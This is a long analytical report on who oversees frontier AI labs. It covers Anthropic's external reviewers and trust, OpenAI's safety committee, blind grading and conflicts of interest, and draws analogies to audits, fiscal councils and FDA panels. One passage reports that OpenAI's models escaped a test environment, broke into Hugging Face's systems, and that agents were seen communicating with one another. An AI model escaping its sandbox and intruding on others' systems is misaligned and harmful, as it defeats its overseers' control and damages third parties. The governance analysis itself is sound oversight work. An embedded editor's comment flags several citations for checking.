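*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with all of this,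 but a reader could easily have assumed that the speedup was well below two, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

A company may have good reason to withhold details that would help criminals or competitors, but its interests can also bias its judgment of what is too sensitive to publish. A reviewer should therefore say whether each removal seems justified and whether it hides something that counts against the company's conclusion. In September 2026, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's full findings on three security incidents. Casar also complained that outsiders could not test the company's assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

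### Who chooses Anthropic's reviewers

Anthropic largely chose METR itself, but it has since given up some control over the choice of reviewers. On April 29, 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. This is a weaker safeguard than random assignment, because the Trust can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly but can't appoint a tougher one whom Anthropic hasn't proposed.

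The Trust's power to request a review matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires one only when two conditions are both met: the risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important for judging the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition is met. The first depends on Anthropic's own conclusion, so if the company sincerely but wrongly believes its model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to ask anyone outside to check. METR's disagreement about the early warning threshold shows that such judgments can be disputed.

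The Trust can close this gap by asking for a review anyway. It had not asked for one on the August report when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but METR reviewed parts of that report under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

Compulsory reviews start after the executives have made their decision, which limits what the reviews can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, then send it to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's and may require this later. That would help, but a reviewer has the best chance of affecting a release before the executives give their approval.

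The rules on who may review are stricter. The reviewing organization, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't have family members, romantic partners or housemates at the company. The reviewer's success shouldn't depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

These rules don't cover ordinary friendship or shared office space. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

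The last point, METR's dependence on companies for access, is the strongest. METR doesn't seem to be short of money. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't review a company that refuses to let it in, so access can influence it in much the way that fees influence an auditor. The social ties are harder to weigh. They may make reviewers reluctant to embarrass friends, but the people who understand these systems best have often worked alongside the people who build them.

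METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have crossed a threshold it had not acknowledged, which counts against the simplest version of the criticism. But in both cases METR also agreed that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR told Anthropic that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep selling.

Using several reviewers would reduce the dependence on METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. If the reviewers divide the work, though, one who sees only the biology section can't judge whether the whole argument holds together, so at least one of them should see everything.

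### What the Gujarat design would look like at an AI lab

A lab has to settle six questions before a review starts. It can keep control over each of them or give some of it up:

| Question | The lab keeps control | The lab gives up control |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer? | Management | An outside body, by lot from a list of qualified reviewers |
| Who pays? | The lab, after each review | A common fund that several labs pay into in advance |
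| What can the reviewer see? | A finished report | Original data, logs and staff |
| When does the review happen? | After the release | Before executives approve the release |
| What can the reviewer publish? | Whatever the lab approves | Its full conclusions, with a list of what the lab removed |
| What follows from a bad review? | The lab decides later | A rule written in advance |

The Gujarat design addresses who picks reviewers and who pays them. A regulator or a joint body could keep a list of qualified reviewers and draw one at random for each risk report. The lab could object to a reviewer only by showing a conflict of interest. It would pay the same amount into the fund whatever the reviewer concluded.

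Random assignment works best with a long list of reviewers, but few organizations can currently assess the most advanced models. With only three on the list, each reviewer would expect to return to the same lab soon. Adding unqualified reviewers would not help, so labs may have to pay to train new ones before random assignment works well. In the meantime, the Trust or a similar body could choose a reviewer from the few available and guarantee it two years of access, which the lab could end only for a serious breach of confidentiality.

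Repeat checks need more adaptation. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that way, so a second team of AI reviewers would have to repeat the factual checks instead. It could count the survey answers again, rerun a test, or compare the public report with the private one.

Random checks usually expose a careless reviewer but often miss a single important mistake. Suppose a risk report makes 100 factual claims and a second team rechecks 20 of them at random. If the first reviewer wrongly accepted ten claims, the second team has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of them. If the reviewer wrongly accepted only one, the chance is 20%. The second team should always recheck the few claims that the conclusion depends on, and choose the rest at random. Under that rule, it would have had to recheck the survey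 result in Anthropic's February report.

A bonus for accuracy should also depend only on checkable facts. If a reviewer earned more for giving the same overall verdict as the second team, it would have a reason to guess that team's verdict. Two teams from the same social circle could then agree on a wrong verdict.

The last row of the table matters because the extra inspections in Gujarat found more violations without clearly reducing pollution. Before the June release, the lab could write down that it will wait if the reviewer finds the evidence for the filter inadequate, even if the reviewer suspects the filter works. Under this rule, a verdict like METR's in May would have delayed a release until the lab had run a better survey.

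### Assurance levels and legal duties

Readers of a review need to know how hard it would have been for the company to mislead the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels for this purpose, from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. By METR's own account, its 2025 review was a long way from the top of such a scale. Such a label would discourage companies from presenting a quick review of a finished document as a full investigation, but it wouldn't show who picked the auditor, so each review should include that information separately.

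Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A legal duty stops a company from skipping the review in an inconvenient year. But Gujarat already had an official audit scheme before the experiment, and its reports were unreliable as long as the plants chose and paid the auditors. Illinois could have the same problem if AI developers choose and pay theirs. The state could test this cheaply by having a second team, chosen without the developers' involvement, repeat a random share of the first year's checks.

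<!-- Note to editor: S9 is not used. The researcher's note says the dspace lead was refused, with word not to seek it elsewhere, and S9 looks like the same paper. The Gujarat account rests on S10 instead, which does not give the sizes of the changes in false compliance reports and emissions that the remit asks for. If S9 is cleared for use, those two figures can be added. Also: the arbitration figures follow the 2021 revision in S14 (14 percentage points, 50%), not the remit's 12% and 40%. The auditor experiment (Bazerman and colleagues) and the assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) are from memory, and the Illinois duty is from the state-of-AI summary; none of the three has a page here, so please check them. -->

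## Standing independent bodies that forecast, advise or approve

Anthropic can decide not to invite METR back. A standing independent body is harder to drop, because it is a permanent council, committee or trust outside management's control. Such bodies can have three different powers. Suppose an AI company sets one up well before the June release:

- **Forecasting.** The body estimates the chance that attackers will get past the filter, and the company has to use that figure when it applies its own release rule.
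- **Advising.** The body recommends releasing the model or waiting, and the executives may ignore it.
- **Approving.** The company can't release the model until the body agrees.

A forecasting body takes the factual judgment away from people with a stake in it, but leaves them the decision. An approving body can stop a release, but may have to rely on the company's estimate of the risk. Companies tend to call the work of all these bodies "oversight", so a reader has to check which power a body has.

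### Official budget forecasts

The best measurements come from government budgets, because forecasts are published every year and can soon be compared with the results. Finance ministers have an interest in optimistic forecasts, since forecasting strong growth lets them promise more spending without raising taxes.

Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, compared official forecasts with results in 24 countries. On average, budgets turned out worse than governments had predicted, by these shares of GDP:

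| Countries | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.28% | 0.93% | 1.90% |
| The 17 in Europe | 0.52% | 1.29% | 2.4% |

In a $1 trillion economy, an error of 1.90% means the budget balance is $19 billion worse than the government expected. Frankel's earlier study of 33 countries found the same pattern, and governments' forecasts were more optimistic during booms.

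Euro countries have promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and the promise seems to have made their forecasts worse. When a euro country was already over the limit, its forecast for the next year was 1.7% of GDP more optimistic than those of non-euro countries that were also over 3%. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro governments predicted a breach two years ahead only once, although they broke the limit more often than the others.

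*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) describes an extreme case, Greece. In 2000 the Greek government predicted that its deficit would be below 2% of GDP in one year and below 1% in two, followed by a surplus. The actual deficit was between 4% and 5%. The government responded by changing its forecasts instead of its budget, and its predictions remained too optimistic for the next ten years.

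Countries that use the euro differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the limit caused the bias. But euro governments were not more optimistic than others in general. They were more optimistic when they were over the limit, which is when a hopeful forecast was most useful to them. Private forecasters readily predicted breaches for the same countries. The figures can't show whether finance ministries believed their own forecasts, but an independent forecaster would help whether they did or not.

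A similar incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause.

### What an independent forecaster can correct

Frankel and Schreger's later study compared governments with private forecasters. The figures show how far each group's average forecast was too optimistic. The budget rows are in percent of GDP and the growth rows in percentage points:

| Forecast | Governments | Private forecasters |
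|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Growth, two years ahead | 1.24 | 1.11 |

When a government's forecast was much more optimistic than private forecasts, it was more likely to prove too optimistic. A parliament could therefore have spotted a doubtful budget before the year began.

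But private forecasters made many of the same mistakes. Using private forecasts would have removed almost half of the average error in two-year-ahead forecasts of the budget balance, but only about a tenth of the error in those of growth. Hardly anyone foresaw the 2008 crisis, whatever their interests. A company that hands its forecasts to outsiders should similarly expect less bias from its own interests, but just as many of the errors that the whole field shares.

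Distance from the government doesn't always keep political pressure out of forecasts either. A 2012 study by Merola and Pérez, which Frankel and Schreger cite, found that the European Commission's forecasts were no better than national governments' and were influenced by similar political pressures.

### Chile's panels and Europe's fiscal councils

Chile relies on outsiders for forecasts used in its budget. Since 2000 its government has set spending according to the revenue it would receive if the economy were growing at its long-run trend and copper, its main export, were selling at its long-run price. Two panels of independent experts estimate the trend and the copper price. The experts submit their numbers separately, and the government drops the extremes and averages the rest. Politicians still choose the budget target.

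Frankel and Schreger think this explains why Chile's budget forecasts weren't too optimistic, even in booms. They say it may also explain why Chile ran a surplus during the 2000–2008 boom, when many other countries did not. That would be an effect at the third level, where the decision itself changes.

Their own data give some reason for caution. Chile's official budget forecasts were too pessimistic by 0.86% of GDP on average, but private forecasters were too pessimistic by 0.94%, so an unexpectedly high copper price may explain much of the good record. Official forecasts of next year's growth, which the panels don't make, were still 0.35 percentage points too high, compared with 0.09 for private forecasters. This gap may be chance, since there are only about 15 years of data, but it would also be expected if the panels removed the bias only from the figures they controlled.

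Other countries have fiscal councils, public bodies that assess the government's budget plans and sometimes publish their own forecasts. Among euro countries over the 3% deficit limit, governments' budget forecasts for the following year were less biased, by 2.7% of GDP, where an independent body also published budget forecasts. No European Union government was legally required to use those forecasts at the time, so publishing a rival figure may help by itself, perhaps because a minister then has to explain the difference. A 2013 law now requires euro governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts produced or endorsed by an independent body.

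*Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) also found tentative evidence that countries with councils make more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and keep to their budget rules more often. In both studies, the councils may not be the cause, because a government that cares about honest forecasts is more likely to create one. Nobody has assigned councils to countries at random, the way researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors.

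### Advice that an agency may reject

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The experts hear from the company and the agency's staff, usually in public, and then vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (2023), Daval, Teng and colleagues compared the FDA's decisions with its advisory committees' votes at meetings from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the vote in 88% of cases. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but turned down only 67% of those they opposed.

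The 88% doesn't measure the committees' influence, because the agency would have reached many of the same decisions without them. To measure influence, the agency would need to record its provisional decision before each meeting and compare it with the final one. An AI company with an advisory board could easily do this.

The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of the eleven committee members voted that the main favorable trial could not serve as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the following June because it reduced deposits in the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study of committee votes. Medicare, the public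 insurer for older Americans, then restricted payment for the drug, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

The agency could therefore legally reject the advice, but because the vote was public, doctors and insurers knew that it had overruled its experts. An AI company that keeps its advisers' recommendations secret can reject them without outsiders knowing, so its advisers have less influence.

### How a body loses its effect

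An organization can weaken a body without changing its formal powers, most simply by not consulting it. According to Daval and colleagues, the FDA held 50 drug advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that normally provides one. The price of government debt fell sharply, and the finance minister lost his job within three weeks. A 2024 law lets the office publish its own assessment if the government announces major measures without requesting one. A body at an AI company needs a similar right to start work without being asked.

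An official who appoints a body's members can change its advice by replacing them. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and named replacements within days. Kennedy said the old members had too many conflicts of interest. Such a complaint can be justified, but the person who makes it shouldn't be free to choose all the successors. Staggered fixed terms would at least make a sudden replacement harder.

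A body can also fail because it learns too little. Like a red team, it can't find what somebody left out of a summary, and part-time members without staff have no time to look for themselves. Without help, no committee that meets a few times a year could check a document like Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.

Finally, an organization can abolish the body. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the head of a conservative research institute, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met or given any advice. Google had chosen the members itself and had no way to settle a dispute about them except to close the council.

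### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has gained power since the company created it in 2024, when it could only make recommendations to the full board. By February 2025, according to OpenAI (2025), it could delay a major release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. When the company restructured that October, the committee became a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.

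The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had delayed models too. He reported no pushback. The testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that had criticized the restructuring.

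These are effects at the third level, which few bodies of this kind can show. The requests for data may matter as much as the formal delays, because a committee can make them without accusing anyone of recklessness. But Kolter didn't say how long the delays were or what the committee found. A week's delay to finish a document would be much weaker evidence than a month's delay to repair a safeguard.

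Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. When the coalition wrote, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors appointed in July ran companies that were important OpenAI customers. The committee's members worked part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they had their own staff. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the committee then relies on support from the company it supervises.

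The coalition also asked what the committee knew before a serious incident that summer, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In May, staff had noticed AI agents communicating with one another. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about either event. The incident happened during internal testing, so the committee could not have prevented it by using its power to delay a release. The committee also has a contractual right to approve some of the company's other actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the terms.

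The closest thing to a reply came on September 9, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who advises the US government, would join its board and the committee. He would also attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October, points out that this raised the number of Foundation directors who are not on the company's board to only two of 11. The agreements had required a second such director by late October anyway. The announcement did not mention any staff for the committee.

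Still, the appointment gave the committee a member who is unlikely to be comfortable with the company's position. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new director, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and urged the public to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could help the public do so by publishing the date, reason and length of every delay the committee requests.

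### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly, mainly through its power to choose directors, who then supervise management. Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders. The Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, as described above.

Anthropic set out the Trust's powers in October 2026, when it filed to go public. The Trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors, and the seven founders together control enough votes to elect the other three. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of the Trust's four seats, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and let employees vote instead. The Trust therefore has full control over only three seats, one short of a majority.

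An empty seat has a similar effect. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, so it had chosen just three of the six directors. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the fourth seat.

The trustees choose their own successors, so management can't simply replace them with friendlier people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put more pressure on the arrangement. The Trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't easily judge how secure the Trust's power is.

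The Trust has clearly affected who sits on the board, but its effect on decisions about models is unknown. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions, but there is no publicly known case of it stopping or delaying a release. The October 2024 version of the scaling policy required the board to consult the Trust before changing it. Outsiders don't know what the trustees advised when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. They may have objected without success, or they may have agreed, possibly for good reasons. A short public statement from the Trust on each major change would let people know which happened.

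In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) argues that leading AI companies all eventually put their finances ahead of their missions when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. The two formal delays in Kolter's testimony are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since delaying a model usually costs money. But the length of the delays is unknown, and they don't show what OpenAI's committee would do if a delay threatened the company's future. The Trust's record is even weaker evidence of what Anthropic's board would do.

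### Giving a panel the forecast

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust can influence who decides or whether a release goes ahead. Neither has Chile's kind of power, to produce an estimate that the company must use. A lab could create a panel for this without giving up control of its products:

1. The board writes a release rule, such as releasing the model only if the chance of serious misuse in the first year is below 2%. It also defines "serious misuse".
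2. An outside body appoints five panelists for fixed terms. They can read the original test results and question staff.
3. Each panelist submits a probability alone. The lab drops the highest and lowest and averages the other three.
4. The lab applies the rule to the panel's figure and publishes its own team's estimate beside it.

Suppose the release team says 1% and the panelists say 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 9%. The average of the middle three is 3%, so the lab waits. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts prevents one very alarmed or very relaxed panelist from deciding the result alone. If the fifth panelist had said 50%, the average would still be 3%.

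The executives could still overrule the panel by changing the rule, but they would have to do it openly, and they couldn't get the same result by persuading themselves that the risk was 1%. The panel's main weakness compared with Chile's is that it may never learn whether its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was right, whereas Chile's economists soon find out what copper sells for. The lab should therefore also ask the panel questions that will be settled within months, such as whether outside testers will get past the filter, and score its answers against the release team's. If the panel does no better than the team over 30 or 40 such questions, the lab has little reason to trust its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

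## Keeping people with a stake out of the judgment

A forecasting panel takes a judgment away from people who want a particular answer. A company can sometimes do the same with its own staff, without needing anyone to reason better, by changing who assesses the evidence, what they know when they read it, and what their pay depends on.

### Reading the file before learning one's role

Two years before they tested the list of weaknesses, Babcock and colleagues used the motorcycle lawsuit in an experiment that varied when students learned which side they were on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some students learned their side before they read the file and guessed the judge's award. Others learned it after they had read the file and written down their guesses, just before negotiating.

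When students knew their role from the start, the two sides' guesses differed by $18,555 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it only after guessing, the average difference was $6,936, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. These students had no side when they guessed, so their difference was ordinary disagreement rather than bias.

Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, but only one had it at stake while reading. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, gives the hypothesis behind the design, that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Once the researchers accounted for each side's beliefs, the timing of the roles no longer seemed to affect settlement.

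The effect was much smaller when Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment, so a company shouldn't expect a drop from 28% to 6%, but changing the order takes very little effort.

People need to read the specific evidence, not just the background, before they have a stake in the outcome. In most of Spamann's classes, students read and discussed the general law on insider trading before they got their roles, then read the case materials knowing which side they would argue. The gap between the two sides was larger in these classes than in the one class that got its roles five days ahead, before reading any of the law. That class also had longer materials and more time to argue, so the comparison can't show that assigning roles later widens the gap. It does suggest that a neutral education in the subject won't protect someone from bias when they read test results as a member of the release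 team.

A company also can't easily turn an advocate into a judge. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's affiliations slanted their private judgments even when they had an incentive to be objective. One explanation is that people more readily recall arguments they have made before. An engineer who spent the spring explaining why a filter works will still remember those explanations after moving to the team that checks it.

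### Assessors who don't know which answer the company needs

Everyone at an AI company knows that it would like its model to be safe enough to release. The company can still hide which pieces of evidence help the release and which hurt it. In the example of the June release, the company counts the filter as beaten if outside testers get usable answers to 5 of 20 questions. Somebody has to decide whether each answer is usable, and a few generous decisions could change the result. The company could organize the grading like this:

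1. Someone outside the release team collects the testers' 20 answers and removes anything that shows where they came from.
2. They mix in answers from a version of the model without the filter, and some harmless answers on the same subjects.
3. Two specialists grade every answer separately, without knowing its source, the release date or the number that would count as a failure.
4. They record their grades and reasons before anyone reveals the sources.
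5. The release team may dispute a grade, but the original stays in the record.

The added answers also test the graders' standard for a usable answer. If the graders call most of the unfiltered model's answers useless, that standard is probably too strict, and they could miss a real failure of the filter.

Suppose the graders find six usable answers, and the head of the release then argues that two of them leave out an important step. The objection may be correct, but removing those two answers would turn a failed test into a passed one. The company should therefore ask the graders to apply the same standard to all the other answers, including any they had rejected as too vague.

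Blind grading can't fix evidence collected with a particular answer in mind. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people questioned suspects about a mock theft. The researchers told some interrogators that 80% of suspects were guilty and others that 20% were. People who then listened to recordings of the interviews judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, but it is plausible because an accusing interrogator can make a suspect sound defensive.

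Testers who expect a filter to hold may similarly give up on an attack too soon. The graders would then be fairly grading the results of a weak test. The company therefore needs testers who gain nothing from the filter's success, as well as blind graders. Paying testers for each successful attack would give them the opposite stake, which would help them find faults but make them poor judges of how serious the faults are.

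### Separating those who start from those who judge

People often keep supporting a project because stopping would mean admitting that they were wrong to start it. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, looked for this pattern in nine years of records from 132 California banks. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. The new managers were apparently more willing to give up on loans that their predecessors had kept on the books.

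That is a change in decisions, the third level of effect, in real organizations with real money at stake. It doesn't show that the new managers judged more accurately. New managers have an interest in writing off too much, because they can blame early losses on the previous manager and look better afterwards. Banks with many bad loans may also be more likely to replace their managers. A company that brings in a new leader to judge a troubled project should therefore ask someone with no stake in either leader's reputation to check the numbers.

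People with a stake can also avoid handing over the decision. In *Banking on Commitment* (2002), McNamara, Moon and Bromiley studied a bank that responded to deteriorating loans with closer monitoring or a new decision-maker. They found signs that staff avoided putting borrowers in the riskier categories that would trigger these measures. Similarly, a release team at an AI company could play down a problem if the decision goes to an independent assessor only when the team reports a serious one. Transferring the decision on a fixed date, whatever the team has found, removes that incentive.

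Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tested remedies that leave the original decision-maker in place. Students chose which of two beers a company should promote, learned that their choice had done badly, and then divided more money between the two beers. They put less into the failing beer if they had set a minimum target beforehand, if the experimenters had made failure less threatening, or if they expected to be judged on how they decided instead of how the beer sold. The minimum target is a decision rule, and the other two remedies concern what people are held accountable for.

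### What people have to answer for, and to whom

Under outcome accountability, a manager answers for how a decision turned out. Under process accountability, the manager explains how they made it: what evidence they looked for, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A manager who answers only for outcomes has a reason to keep a failing project going, because it might still recover, while canceling it makes the failure certain.

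In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under narrow conditions. People have to know, before they form an opinion, that they will be questioned about it. They also have to be unaware of the audience's own views. The audience has to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and the reasoning than about a particular result.

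People who know the views of the person they answer to tend to adopt them, which saves thought and pleases that person. Having to explain a position they have already committed to makes people look for justifications. An AI company can easily create both problems. If the chief executive says in April that the model will come out in June, then asks the safety team in late May to defend its assessment, the team knows which answer the executive wants and has already committed to an assessment.

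The company would do better to tell assessors, before they see any results, that they will have to explain their reasoning to two specialists from elsewhere in the company. The specialists would not share their opinions of the model until the assessors had finished. The chief executive would also stay silent about the date, or at least not announce it publicly.

Process accountability has a weakness too, because people can learn to produce impressive paperwork. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability in a long forecasting tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the difference grew over time. The second group helped others more, because they explained their reasoning better.

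This is consistent with the beer experiment, because the forecasters made many predictions and soon learned the results, whereas the students had one failing project to defend. A lab should therefore score its assessors' accuracy on questions that will be settled within months. When the question is whether a release could contribute to a catastrophe, it should judge their reasoning, since the absence of a catastrophe wouldn't by itself show that their process was good.

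### Telling people about a conflict of interest

Many organizations let people with a stake take part as long as they declare it. Disclosure is popular because it requires nobody to give anything up. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look gave them a suggestion. The experimenters paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and told some participants how their adviser was paid. In round figures, the results were:

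| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected to be discounted, or because they felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned. Either way, the participants could not tell how much to correct for it.

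Later experiments limit this result. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure helped when the people receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict at all. Advisers avoided conflicts more often when they would have to disclose them, and so gave better advice. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private.

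Stating in an AI company's risk report that its authors own shares in the company would give readers almost nothing to act on, since most of them already assume it. A declaration is more useful before the company chooses the authors, when it can still pick someone else. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore wanted to remove the incentives that bias auditors, and did not expect penalties or disclosure to solve the problem.

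### When most of the staff own shares

Removing the incentives is difficult at a company that pays much of its staff partly in stock. Suppose a safety assessor holds $2 million in company stock and expects a long delay to lower its price by 5%. By that estimate, the delay would cost the assessor $100,000. If the assessor would also get a $30,000 bonus for releasing the model on time, removing the bonus would still leave most of their financial stake in place.

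Recusal means that a person with a stake in a decision takes no part in it. A company can't recuse every shareholder, because nobody would be left to decide, but it can recuse those with the most at stake, such as the head of the release and anyone whose bonus or promotion depends on it. They should submit the facts in writing, answer questions, and leave before the others discuss the decision. If they stay but don't vote, their colleagues still have to criticize the project in front of them.

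The company could pay the few people whose main job is to judge risk in cash or shares in a broad fund, worth the same as the stock their colleagues receive. This will seem like a bad deal if the company's value is rising quickly, so it may have to pay them more. It would also have to deal with company stock they already own, perhaps by letting them sell it before they start. These assessors would still depend on the company for their jobs, so their bonuses and reviews should come from someone outside the product departments. The central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat followed the same principle.

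Anthropic applies a rule of this kind to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune (2026). That removes their most obvious financial reason to favor a release. But the trustees, who choose directors and advise, don't write the risk reports. They depend for most of their information on the staff, who may own a great deal of stock.

Fortune also reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of their decisions, but they still have a stake. If a founder held $10 billion of stock, a 5% fall in the price would cost them $100 million of what they meant to keep and $400 million of what they meant to give away. A founder who cares about the causes that would receive the money has a reason to mind the second loss too, and may find that reason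 more respectable. The founders can also give the shares away without losing voting control, so they would still make the decisions.

OpenAI relies instead on its directors' duty to consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. This helps a director who already thinks a release is too dangerous, because shareholders can't easily complain that the director ignored their profits. It does less to prevent interest-driven belief, because a director who wants the company to prosper can sincerely conclude that an early release serves the mission and feel that they have obeyed the rule. The duty is similar here to Spamann's reminder to be neutral, which had no clear effect on the gap between the two sides.

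Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this duty because of incidents at the company over the previous year. Those incidents show that something went wrong with safety, but they don't show what the directors had considered. The coalition's complaints about procedure are easier to check. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, and the board itself may decide whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence. Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards must take annual training on their duties, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide. A published rule that a director whose firm is a major customer must leave the room would be more useful than more training.

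### Loyalty to a different group

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The impossibility of auditor independence* (1997) that auditors can't be impartial while the client hires and pays them. One of their reasons is that people worry less about harming a statistical victim than about harming someone they know. An auditor knows the client's managers but not the investors who might lose money. Similarly, a safety assessor knows the release team but not the people a model might harm.

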